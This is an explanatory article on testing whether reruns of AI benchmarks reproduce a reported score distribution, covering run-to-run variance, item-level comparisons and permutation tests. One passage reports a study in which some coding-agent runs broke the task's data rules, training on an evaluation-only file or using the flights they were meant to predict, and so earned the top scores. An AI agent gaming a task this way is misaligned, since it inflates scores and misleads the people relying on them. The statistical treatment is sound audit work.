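# Testing Whether Reruns of an AI Benchmark Reproduce a Reported Score Distribution

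## What a reported AI score is and what it means to reproduce it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish the share their system gets right, and other people use that number to choose between models and to judge how fast the field is progressing. Most current systems answer with some randomness, so running the same benchmark again usually gives a different score. A published score is therefore one observation, or the average of a few, from a distribution of scores the system could have produced. Most of the statistical methods for comparing such distributions are much older than language models.

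Suppose a report gives a coding agent (a language model plus software that lets it use tools) a score of 34.4% on a benchmark, or 172 of 500 tasks solved. A second team runs the same agent on the same tasks and it solves 160, or 32%. Has the second team reproduced the result?

The figures are close to a real case. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran an agent built on DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from GitHub. The scores averaged 34.4% and ranged from 31.6% to 37.0%, although the researchers changed nothing between runs. A score of 32% falls within that range, but it would not be unusual for a slightly damaged copy of the same agent either, so nobody could tell from that score alone which of the two had been run.

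### Runs, items and why scores vary

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A run is one complete pass of a system through all the items, and it produces one run-level score, such as the share of items solved. (Machine learning papers also use "run" to mean one training of a model.) A rerun is a later run, usually by an outsider, made to check a reported result. The run-to-run standard deviation, written σ, measures how far run-level scores typically fall from their average when nobody changes anything on purpose. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, it was 1.5 percentage points.

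Much of the variation starts inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely candidate. Even at temperature zero, where the model is meant to always choose the top candidate, its text can vary between runs because rounding errors in the arithmetic depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. Bjarnason and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3-32B, ten times at temperature zero, and its scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

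Small differences grow when the system acts in several steps. In two temperature-zero runs on the same task, Qwen3-32B produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business web applications, one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, even though the testers reset the software to an identical state each time.

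Tools and environments also add variation, for instance when a command times out. So do graders. Another language model often marks free-text answers, and it may give the same answer different marks on different days.

### Three meanings of reproduction

Researchers use the word "reproducible" to mean many different things. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorts 101 papers into eight topics that have all been called reproducibility. Several of its definitions depend on whether the work is done by the original authors with their own code, another team with the same code, or another team with new code or data. For a benchmark score, it is more useful to ask which results must match.

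Reproducing a score could mean reproducing the outputs themselves, bit for bit. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, calls an experiment "outcome reproducible" when the repeat produces the same outcome as the original, which for a benchmark would mean the same answer to every item. Many language models can't meet this standard because their outputs vary even at temperature zero. Meeting it would also prove little about the score. Sego, König and colleagues (2024), who work on random simulations in fields such as biology, point out in *EFECT* that replaying individual simulations does not help if the modeller ran too few of them or picked which to show. Similarly, a team that exactly replays a lucky benchmark run will get the same unusually high score.

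Comparing scores item by item helps locate faults. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, describes local reruns of three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation suite. On one benchmark, about 92% of the item scores matched the official ones, which is consistent with random sampling. On another, the official records for one model contained empty answers with a score of zero, while the local rerun produced real text and scored slightly above zero. Someone comparing only the averages could easily have missed this serving fault, because both were low.

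A second meaning of reproduction is reaching the same conclusion. Gundersen defines reproducibility in general as independent investigators drawing the same conclusions by following the original documentation, even if their raw outcomes differ. In AI evaluation the conclusion is often a ranking, which can be too lenient or too strict a test. The DeepSWE-preview agent averaged 34.4%, while Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, averaged 23.9% with the same tools. If a rerun of DeepSWE-preview scored 28%, the ranking would hold, but the score would be a sign that something had gone badly wrong. A third model, Devstral-2, averaged 34.9%, only 0.5 points above DeepSWE-preview. With a σ of 1.5 points for both, single runs would put these two models in the wrong order about two times in five, even if nothing was wrong with either run.

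The remaining meaning of reproducing a score is that the reported runs and the reruns come from the same distribution of scores. Sego and colleagues use this meaning for simulations, and it suits AI benchmarks too because in both cases individual results are supposed to vary while the pattern of variation should stay fixed. "Reproduction" has this meaning from here on. It assumes that both teams measured the same model and served and scored it in the same way.

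Comparing averages is not enough to establish that reruns reproduce a reported score distribution. Princeton University researchers note in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that two models with identical accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. On the 500-item benchmark, an agent that always solves the same 172 items scores 34.4% in every run, so its σ is zero. An agent with an independent 34.4% chance of solving each item has the same average but a σ of 2.1 points.

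Two sets of scores can have the same average and σ and still be distributed differently, as Sego and colleagues warn. For example, an agent might score about 34.9% in nine runs out of ten and about 29.9% in the tenth, because a server it depends on sometimes fails. Its average would be 34.4% and its σ 1.5 points, the same as for the DeepSWE-preview agent, whose scores spread more evenly around the middle. If DeepSWE-preview's scores follow a bell curve, it should score below 31% about once in 85 runs, while the agent with the unreliable server does so once in ten. This difference matters to anyone who has to rely on a single run, and the average and σ don't reveal it.

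### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarms and power

A statistical test is used to decide whether to reject a claim called the null hypothesis. For reruns, this is usually the claim that the reported runs and the reruns come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The tester picks a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The threshold sets the false alarm rate, so at 0.05 about one in twenty reruns of an unchanged system will fail the test by chance. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a specified difference is real.

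To apply these ideas to the opening example, we treat the reported average of 34.4% and the σ of 1.5 points as exact and assume that scores follow a bell curve. That assumption is reasonable here because Bjarnason and colleagues checked it for twelve combinations of model, tools and temperature and found a clear departure in only one, though with ten runs each they could have detected only large departures. The second team's 32% is 2.4 points below the average, or 1.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 11% of runs land at least that far from the average in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.11, which is above 0.05, so the team cannot reject the null hypothesis. It could have rejected it only with a score below about 31.5% or above about 37.3%.

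Suppose the second team's copy is worse and would average 32.4% over many runs, two points lower. A single rerun would fall below 31.5%, revealing the fault, only about 27% of the time. This chance of detecting a real fault is the test's power. Testing the average of four reruns would raise the power to about 76%.

The number of runs behind the reported figure also matters. If the 34.4% came from one run, a gap of 2.4 points is even weaker evidence of a real difference, because two single runs of an unchanged agent with this σ differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

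Low statistical power is a practical problem for anyone who wants to audit published scores. The research group Epoch AI compared published scores for eight models with its own measurements on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each model, the null hypothesis was that the published score came from the same distribution as Epoch's. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.32, so Epoch rejected none of the hypotheses and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The data are compatible with that conclusion, but the standard errors (the standard deviations of the estimates) of Epoch's own scores ranged from 2 to 3.2 points. A published score therefore had to be off by roughly 4 to 6 points before the test would flag it, and the test would probably have missed a three-point overstatement.

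### How often anyone checks

Outside checks are uncommon. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models (those whose parameters anyone can download). The 40 were a random sample of the 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. Twenty-two of the 40 copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. Eight reran the models they compared against under one setup, and eight included a third-party evaluation.

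These counts are tentative. Two language models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and no human has yet checked the result. The sample goes back to 2020 and excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, which are probably the hardest to check. Still, the two coders agreed fairly well on these particular questions, and a great many reports would have to be miscoded for the true count to be a majority rather than eight out of 40.

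Copying a score matters because the copy includes any luck in the original run. The DeepSWE-preview agent's reported score would have been 37.0% if it had come only from the agent's best run. If a rival team copied that figure into a comparison table, its own agent, with a true average of 35.5%, would appear worse than DeepSWE-preview, even though DeepSWE-preview's average is a point lower.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found the same scarcity in a larger set of about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Run-to-run variation of the size seen on SWE-bench Verified would rarely produce a gap that large between two single runs, so differences in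 how the organisations tested probably account for much of it. Readers can rarely check this, because 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, lists three published scores for Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 25, a mathematics competition: 92.92 from Red Hat AI, 90.36 from NVIDIA and 89.48 from Li Auto. The competition has 30 problems, so the score from a single pass must be a multiple of 3.33. None of these scores is, so each must be an average over repeated passes. Without the number of passes and the spread between them, nobody can say whether the 3.4-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is surprising.

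Official guidance does not yet specify how close a rerun should come to the reported score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was written for outside evaluators on behalf of ten governments and the bodies that work with them. It recommends an early check that results are "broadly consistent with developer-reported scores", to catch models that a provider is serving in a degraded state, and tells evaluators to investigate "substantial discrepancies". It gives no number for either phrase, and no single number would work because the size of a meaningful difference depends on how many runs are averaged. For the agent in the opening example, a difference of 2.4 points is ordinary chance variation if it comes from one rerun, but the same difference between the average of ten reported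 runs and the average of ten reruns would be strong evidence that something had changed.

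## Which distribution is compared: whole runs, items or repeated attempts at one item

Ten runs of a 500-item pass/fail benchmark produce a table of 5,000 ones and zeros, with one row per run and one column per item. "The score distribution" can mean the distribution across whole runs, across items, or across repeated attempts at one item. The same data can pass a test on one of these distributions and fail a test on another.

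Averaging each row gives one score per run, so the distribution of run-level scores has ten observations. The run is the independent unit, meaning that each run varies independently of the others. Averaging over 500 items makes each score less variable, but the sample size is still ten rather than 5,000.

A single row gives the distribution of item scores within one run. The independent unit is the item, which makes sense if the items are a sample from a larger pool that the tester wants to learn about. This distribution gives little evidence about whether a rerun reproduced a result, because two runs that each solve 172 of 500 tasks have the same distribution of ones and zeros even if they have no solved task in common.

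Each of the table's 500 columns gives the distribution of repeated outcomes on one item. For a pass/fail item, this distribution is fully described by the solve probability p_i, the long-run share of attempts at item i that succeed. The independent unit is the attempt, as long as nothing makes attempts in the same run succeed or fail together.

### How much run-level scores should vary

The solve probabilities determine how far run-level scores spread. Count a success on item i as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average outcome is p_i. A success lies 1 − p_i above that average and happens with probability p_i, while a failure lies p_i below it and happens with probability 1 − p_i. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

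p_i(1 − p_i)² + (1 − p_i)p_i² = p_i(1 − p_i).

If the outcomes on different items are independent, their variances add. The score is the number of successes divided by the number of items N, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N². So the run-level variance is

σ² = [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2) + … + p_N(1 − p_N)] / N².

The textbook binomial formula, σ² = p̄(1 − p̄)/N, where p̄ is the average solve probability and N is the number of items, assumes that all items are equally hard. For 500 items and an average solve probability of 34.4%, it gives the standard deviation of 2.1 points mentioned earlier, compared with the 1.5 points measured for the DeepSWE-preview agent.

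The gap comes from unequal difficulty. Tang and Tang (2019) review the mathematics of adding up successes with different probabilities in *The Poisson binomial distribution*. Applied to the score, their variance formula is σ² = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V]/N, where V is the variance of the solve probabilities across items. For a given average, the score varies less between runs when the items differ more, because an item the agent always or never solves adds no variation. Wassily Hoeffding proved that the spread is widest when all items are equally difficult, so the binomial figure is an upper limit on the spread for independent items. The limit also holds for items with partial credit between 0 and 1, because no such score can vary more than a pass/fail score with the same average.

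A σ of 1.5 points implies that the solve probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.34, which means many of them lie near 0 or 1. The totals from ten runs can't establish this, because they are compatible with any σ from about 1.0 to 2.7 points. The item results are much stronger evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that the agent would solve 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one. If every task had a solve probability of 0.344, those figures would be 0.5% and 88%. The measured σ also fell below the binomial figure in all twelve combinations of model, tools and temperature that they ran.

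A tester who has only an average score can still get a better estimate of σ than the binomial formula gives. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that solve probabilities on many benchmarks are close to a U-shaped curve, the beta distribution with parameters p̄ and 1 − p̄. Under that curve, the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is half of p̄(1 − p̄), so σ is the binomial figure divided by √2. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, σ is then 1.5 points.

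With a few runs and item-by-item results, the tester can estimate σ directly. If an agent solved an item in a fraction f of R runs, the best estimate of p_i(1 − p_i) for that item is f(1 − f) × R/(R − 1). Averaging this over the items and dividing by N estimates σ². Wang compared this method with the usual method of taking the standard deviation of the run totals, in a simulation with 100 questions, five runs and a 50% chance of success on each question. The estimate of σ² from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the items. The typical error in σ is about 35% from the totals and under 2% from the items. A 50% chance of success on every question is the most favourable case for the item method, so its advantage on real benchmarks is smaller.

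The spread of a few run totals can be misleading. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early coding agent, reports six runs with GPT-4 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The average score was 17.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, although results on individual tasks changed considerably between runs. The same data give an average chance of 23.89% of solving a task at least once in two attempts. If p_i is the chance of solving task i in one attempt, the difference between the two-attempt and one-attempt rates is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), because 1 − (1 − p_i)² − p_i = p_i(1 − p_i). That difference is 0.0595, which implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points for the run score, nearly three times the figure from the totals. If 1.4 is right, six runs would agree this closely only about one time in fifty, and an auditor who took 0.49 as the true standard deviation would raise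 false alarms on most honest reruns.

### When scores vary more than the items allow

A σ well above the binomial figure needs a different explanation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one agent 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require an agent to find and use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The binomial formula gives 4.7 points for 95 tasks at that average, and Wang's curve gives 3.3.

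Vaghasiya and colleagues point to two sources of variation. The agent behaves differently in each run, and so does the grader, which uses one language model call to write new marking criteria for each task and another to judge the agent's work against them. Both make the measurement less reliable, but they cannot explain a σ above 4.7 if the grader draws its criteria and verdicts separately for each task. A random grader changes the probability that a task passes, but the binomial ceiling holds whatever those probabilities are, as long as tasks pass or fail independently.

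The spread can exceed the ceiling only if results on different items rise and fall together. The full variance formula has an extra term for this, twice the sum of the covariances between every pair of items, divided by N². With 95 items there are 4,465 pairs, so tiny covariances add up. If all the items were equally hard, an average correlation of 0.003 between them would be enough to raise σ from 4.7 to 5.4. A tool server that was down for a whole run, or a change to the agent's model or the grading model partway through the series, could produce such a correlation. Adding items would not help much, because it shrinks only the independent part of the variance.

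However, 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 4.2 to 7.6 points, which includes 4.7. A true σ of 4.7 would produce a measured value of 5.4 or more about 15% of the time. The case for a shared cause depends mostly on comparing 5.4 with a figure below 4.7, which is more realistic because LiveMCPBench tasks are surely not all equally hard. If σ is 3.3, a measured value of 5.4 or more would occur less than once in a thousand such series. The published totals can't show which figure is right, but applying the calculation above to the item results could.

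### Changes that cancel out in the total

Suppose a provider updates a model, and on a 500-item benchmark 100 items go from a solve probability of 0.2 to 0.4 while 100 others go from 0.4 to 0.2. The distribution of run-level scores, including its mean and σ, stays the same because it depends only on the list of solve probabilities, not on which items they belong to. No test of run-level scores could detect this change, however many runs it used.

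Comparing results item by item easily reveals the update's effect, although no single item is enough to show it. With ten runs before the update and ten after, an item that improved would typically go from two successes to four, which gives a p-value of about 0.63 when that item is tested alone. The comparison therefore combines the items by squaring each one's change in success rate, so that gains and losses don't cancel, and adding up the squares. Over the 200 changed items, the total should be about 16, compared with about 8 from chance if the update had done nothing to them. The other 300 items add the same amount on average in both cases, and the total over all 500 items has a standard deviation of at most 1.5. The update should therefore raise the total by at least five standard deviations.

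Whether this counts as a failure to reproduce depends on what the score is for. It doesn't matter to someone who wants only the headline number, but someone auditing whether a provider still serves the model that produced the reported score can conclude that it probably doesn't.

### Reshuffling labels within items

To turn the sum of squared differences into a p-value, the tester needs to know how large the sum gets when nothing has changed. The tester can estimate this by reshuffling the data. For each item separately, the tester pools the 20 outcomes and randomly labels ten "reported" and the other ten "reruns". The tester then recomputes the sum over all items, and repeats the reshuffling several thousand times. The p-value is the share of reshuffled sums at least as large as the real one.

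Outcomes are swapped only within an item, so each item stays as easy or hard as it was. Items that the agent solved in all 20 runs, or in none, contribute zero in every shuffle. A test may swap only observations that would be interchangeable if the null hypothesis were true. An attempt at a hard task is interchangeable with another attempt at the same task, but not with an attempt at an easy one. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this restricted exchangeability and describes how to confine the swaps to blocks of related observations. AI evaluators already use it to compare different models. For example, *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of the code they write, shuffles which model produced which solution only within each cell of its results.

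*Model Equality Testing* (2024), which tests whether an API serves the model it is supposed to, pools two samples of outputs and splits the pool at random. This works when the prompts in each sample are also random draws. When both teams have run the same fixed list of items, shuffling outputs across items mixes differences in difficulty into the estimate of chance variation.

The same mistake occurs without any shuffling when someone compares two single runs with the standard test for two percentages. That test treats the 500 outcomes in each run as an independent sample of tasks. At an average of 34.4%, it assumes that the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. For the DeepSWE-preview agent the true figure is 2.1 points, because both runs use the same tasks, some easy and some hard. The standard test therefore rejects only when the gap reaches 5.9 points, although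 4.2 would be enough. It raises a false alarm in about one in 180 comparisons rather than the intended one in 20, and it would detect a real five-point drop only about 34% of the time, compared with 65% for a test that used the correct figure.

Wang shows a similar gain for comparisons between different models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the tester ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing the answers by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

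Reshuffling labels separately within each item assumes that outcomes on different items are independent. If a server failure lowers the results on 50 items in one run, reshuffling scatters those failures across both groups, so the sum of squared differences varies too little between reshuffles and the test raises too many false alarms. When the run-level σ is suspiciously large, the tester should instead reshuffle the labels of whole runs, which keeps each run's 500 results together. The test can still use the sum of squared differences as its measure.

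Reshuffling whole runs requires more runs. Three runs per side can be divided in only 20 ways, and because swapping the two groups leaves the sum unchanged, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least four runs per side. Ten runs per side can be divided in 184,756 ways, which is plenty.

Scores can also be dependent within blocks smaller than a run. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on setting up software environments, has families of task variants that share much of their structure. To compare two models, the test treats each family as the independent unit, however many tasks it contains, and swaps the models' labels for the whole family at once. The 14 families allow 16,384 combinations of swaps. For Gemini-3.6-Flash against Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, only 24 of these gave a difference as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.0015. Blocks can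 also be nested, as when several runs share a day and a server, and *Multi-level block permutation* extends the restricted shuffle to such cases.

### The same problems or new ones

Choosing the wrong unit can make the stated uncertainty too large or too small, depending on the question. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, under each of two prompts. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result, solved or failed, in all five runs.

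Five runs of 99 problems give 495 outcomes. Pooling them as independent draws with one common chance of success gives a 95% confidence interval 8.6 points wide for GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%. The correct interval for the model's score on these same 99 problems over many more runs is only 4.1 points wide, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as chance variation. For new problems of the same kind, the correct interval is 18.2 points wide, because the study sampled only 99 problems and pooling treats the 495 outcomes as if each came from a different one. Across 14 of the models (Zhou and colleagues left out two with inconsistent settings), the pooled interval was typically about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

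On the second question, repeating runs averages out the random variation within each problem, but not the variation that comes from which problems the benchmark contains. Zhou and colleagues express this limit as a variance ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited repetition can reduce a score's variance. It equals 1 + w/b, where w is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) and b is the variance of the solve probabilities across problems. Across models, the median ceiling was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for new problems by only 14%.

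Reruns are still worthwhile for an auditor of a published benchmark, because the auditor uses the same problems and the ceiling does not apply. The variance of the average score is w/(NR), where R is the number of runs, so it falls towards zero as R grows. For GPT-4.1 on these problems, σ is about 2.3 points for one run and 1.0 for the average of five.

These numbers depend on the requested temperature, which was 0.3. Many evaluations use a higher one, which would probably leave fewer problems with extreme pass rates. At 0.3, σ was typically about half the binomial figure, so Wang's rule of dividing by √2 would have overestimated it. Zhou and colleagues also looked for effects shared by a whole run. Averaged over the 14 models, pass rates differed by at most 0.8 points between the five runs with the main prompt, and a test for differences between runs gave a p-value of 0.90. But the five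 "runs" were sets of requests in a single batch job, and the provider processed them in an unknown order. The check could not have detected a model that changed over the hours of the job, or a provider that returned a stored answer each time.

### The shape of run-level distributions

Sums of many independent outcomes tend towards a bell curve, even when the outcomes have different probabilities. Tang and Tang quote a bound on the error. The chance of scoring at or below any given level differs from the bell-curve value by at most 0.79 divided by the standard deviation of the number of items solved. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, that standard deviation is 7.5 tasks, so the error is at most about 0.11, and it is normally much smaller. A run-level distribution that is clearly lopsided or has two humps is therefore another sign that something shared by a whole run varies between runs.

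Machine learning research offers many examples of scores that do not follow a bell curve, but most of it varies something other than reruns of a fixed model. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained image classifiers and forecasting models 100 times each, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Of the 122 resulting distributions, 71 departed detectably from a bell curve, 39 of them substantially. Forecasting models produced 37 of those 39. Each score comes from a newly trained model, and the training seed affects that model's answers to every test question at once, so the argument from independent items does not apply. The results are a good reason to distrust bell curves when comparing training methods, but only a weak reason to distrust them when rerunning a model whose weights stay fixed.

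A benchmark with a single long task also has no averaging across items to reduce the variation between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the single task of improving a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each, 312 runs in all, and scored every delivered program on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score was the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.

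With a million flights, the standard error of each program's score is about 0.0005. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, more than 20 times as large. Treating each flight as the independent unit would therefore make almost any two runs of the same pairing look significantly different. A claim about the agent needs many programs, because the flights only measure how good one program is. Even the gap between the best and worst pairing averages, 0.0095, was smaller than the typical spread within a pairing. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs for two pairings with the same model, the worse pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

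The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the task's rules on data. Ten of the 312 runs did so, five by training on a labelled file meant only for evaluation and five by computing features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 and the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, but barely changed the gap between the pairing averages. An auditor who excludes rule-breaking runs will therefore get a different distribution from a developer who kept them, even if the agent is identical.

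A small set of reruns will often miss such a tail. If 10 runs in 312 break the rules, ten reruns have about a 72% chance of containing none. In the pairing with the most violations, 5 of 52 runs, the chance is still 36%. Two teams' averages over ten runs can match even if only one team saw any rule-breaking scores.

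## Standard two-sample tests and what a report must contain to allow them

Let F(x) be the chance that a reported run scores x or less, and G(x) the same chance for a rerun. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that F(x) = G(x) for every x. A difference in average, spread or tails makes it false.

The standard tests make two assumptions. One is that all observations are independent, both within each sample and across the two, as Goerg and Kaiser (2009) stress in *Nonparametric testing of distributions*. A provider that returns stored answers violates this assumption. If the stored answers date from the reported runs, the two samples will look more alike than they should.

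The other premise is that each sample comes from one unchanging distribution. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not guarantee this for their coding agents, because the companies hosting the models could change the software build, load or routing at any time. To check for drift, they compared the first and second halves of a further 156 runs on a larger model, and the average scores matched to four decimal places. This comparison would detect a steady drift, but not a fault that came and went within each half.

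A small p-value can come from a violated assumption of the test as well as from a real difference between F and G, and readers can't tell which from the p-value alone.

### What each test measures

Welch's t-test compares two averages by dividing the gap between them by the gap's standard error, √(s₁²/m + s₂²/n), where m and n are the numbers of runs and s₁ and s₂ are the sample standard deviations. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend it as the default for comparing two AI agents that search for security holes, partly because it does not assume that the two agents' scores vary equally. They pair it with Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical standard deviation of the runs' scores, because a large gap may not be statistically significant when there are few runs. Welch's test can't detect a change in spread or shape that leaves the average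 unchanged.

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It pairs every reported run with every rerun and counts how often the reported run scores higher. If F = G, this should happen in about half the pairs. A single extreme score barely changes the count, although it can change an average a lot.

However, Mann–Whitney can miss a difference in shape. Goerg and Kaiser describe an economics experiment in which 20 people in Germany and 20 in China each chose how much of ten units of play money to send to a partner. Fourteen of the Germans sent between two and six units, but only six of the Chinese did, and the rest sent less than two or more than six. The Mann–Whitney p-value was still 0.39, because the Chinese participant sent more in about 58% of the cross-country pairs (counting a tie as half), which is close enough to 50% that the test found no significant difference.

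The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative distributions. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap at any score x between the share of reported runs at or below x and the share of reruns at or below x. Any difference between F and G creates a gap at some x, so the test will detect it with enough runs.

The Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests add up the squared gaps at every observed score instead of keeping only the largest gap. Anderson–Darling also divides each squared gap by H(1 − H), where H is the share of all runs, from both samples, at or below that score. This product is small at both ends of the range, so dividing by it gives more weight to unusually low and high scores.

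Scores on a 500-item pass/fail benchmark move in steps of 0.2 points, so runs often tie. Eight runs of the DeepSWE-preview agent would include at least one tie about two times in three. Ties hardly affect Welch's test. Mann–Whitney can count a tied pair as half, but its standard tables assume no ties. The usual Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values assume a continuous distribution, as noted in the documentation for SciPy, a Python scientific computing library. Ties tend to make these p-values too large, so the test misses real differences.

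*ThreadBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated online discussions, repeatedly compared two random groups of 150 real discussions from the same source. At a threshold of 0.05, the Mann–Whitney test rejected 5.0% of the comparisons, as it should, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected only about 3%. Ties may have contributed to the lower Kolmogorov–Smirnov rate.

A tester can avoid the problem by calculating the p-value from reshuffles of the actual scores, ties included. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this for the Mann–Whitney test.

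### A permutation test on eight runs

Suppose a developer reports four runs that solved 168, 172, 175 and 177 of 500 tasks, and an auditor's four reruns solve 160, 164, 167 and 173. The averages are 173 and 166, a gap of seven tasks, or 1.4 percentage points.

The auditor must choose the test statistic before seeing the reruns. Here it is the size of the gap between the two averages, in either direction. The auditor then pools the eight scores and lists every way of labelling four of them "reported" and the other four "reruns". There are 70 ways. The eight scores add up to 1,356, so the gap is seven tasks or more only if the "reported" group totals at least 692 or at most 664. Four divisions reach 692:

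- 172 + 173 + 175 + 177 = 697
- 168 + 173 + 175 + 177 = 693
- 167 + 173 + 175 + 177 = 692
- 168 + 172 + 175 + 177 = 692, the real division

Swapping the two groups in each of these gives four more divisions, with totals of 664 or less. The exact p-value is therefore 8/70, or 0.114, and the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.09. Cohen's d is 1.5, a large difference, but four runs per side are too few to establish it.

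The statistician R. A. Fisher used the same 70 divisions in a 1935 experiment, which Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) describe in *Randomization Inference*. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. Someone who was only guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly, so a perfect result would have a p-value of 1/70.

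For larger samples, testers usually draw random reshuffles instead of listing every division. If b of M random reshuffles are at least as extreme as the real data, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + M). Adding 1 to both b and M includes the real arrangement, which is always at least as extreme as itself. Without this adjustment, the p-value could be zero, as Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*.

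Ramdas and colleagues also warn against reshuffling within a hand-picked set of arrangements. One such set contains only balanced divisions, in which each new group takes half its runs from each team. In the example, two of the 36 balanced divisions have a gap of at least seven tasks, which would give a p-value of 0.056, half the correct figure.

### Why reshuffling works

The permutation test requires scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same scores is equally likely, but they don't have to follow a bell curve. If the eight runs are exchangeable, each of the 70 divisions had the same chance of being the real one, given the eight scores. No more than eight of the 70 can have a p-value of 8/70 or less, so the chance of such a p-value is at most 8/70.

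This argument holds for any statistic the tester chose in advance, such as the gap between averages, D, or the gap between the two teams' worst runs. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the general result in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

Runs can be exchangeable without being independent, although independent runs from one distribution are always exchangeable. Suppose all eight runs took place on one day, in random order, and a slow server lowered every score by two points. The scores would share a common influence, but every ordering would still be equally likely, so the test would be valid. If the reruns instead took place on a separate day and the server was slow only on that day, the scores would no longer be exchangeable, and the test would reject too often for an auditor who wants to know whether the model has changed.

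A rejection shows that the distributions differ, but not necessarily that their averages do, even if the test statistic is the gap between averages. Suppose ten reported runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, 50 reruns have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the true averages are equal. The variance of the gap is 3²/10 + 1²/50 = 0.92. By a large-sample result that Ritzwoller and colleagues present, the variance of the reshuffled gaps is about 3²/50 + 1²/10 = 0.28. Because the reshuffled gaps vary too little, the test rejects about 28% of the time.

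This is a false alarm only if the goal is to compare averages, because the two spreads really are different. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) proposes dividing the gap by its standard error, as Welch's test does, both in the original data and after each reshuffle. The test stays exact when F = G, and in large samples it also has the right false alarm rate for comparing averages. Using equal numbers of runs on both sides also fixes the problem in large samples.

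### What each kind of report permits

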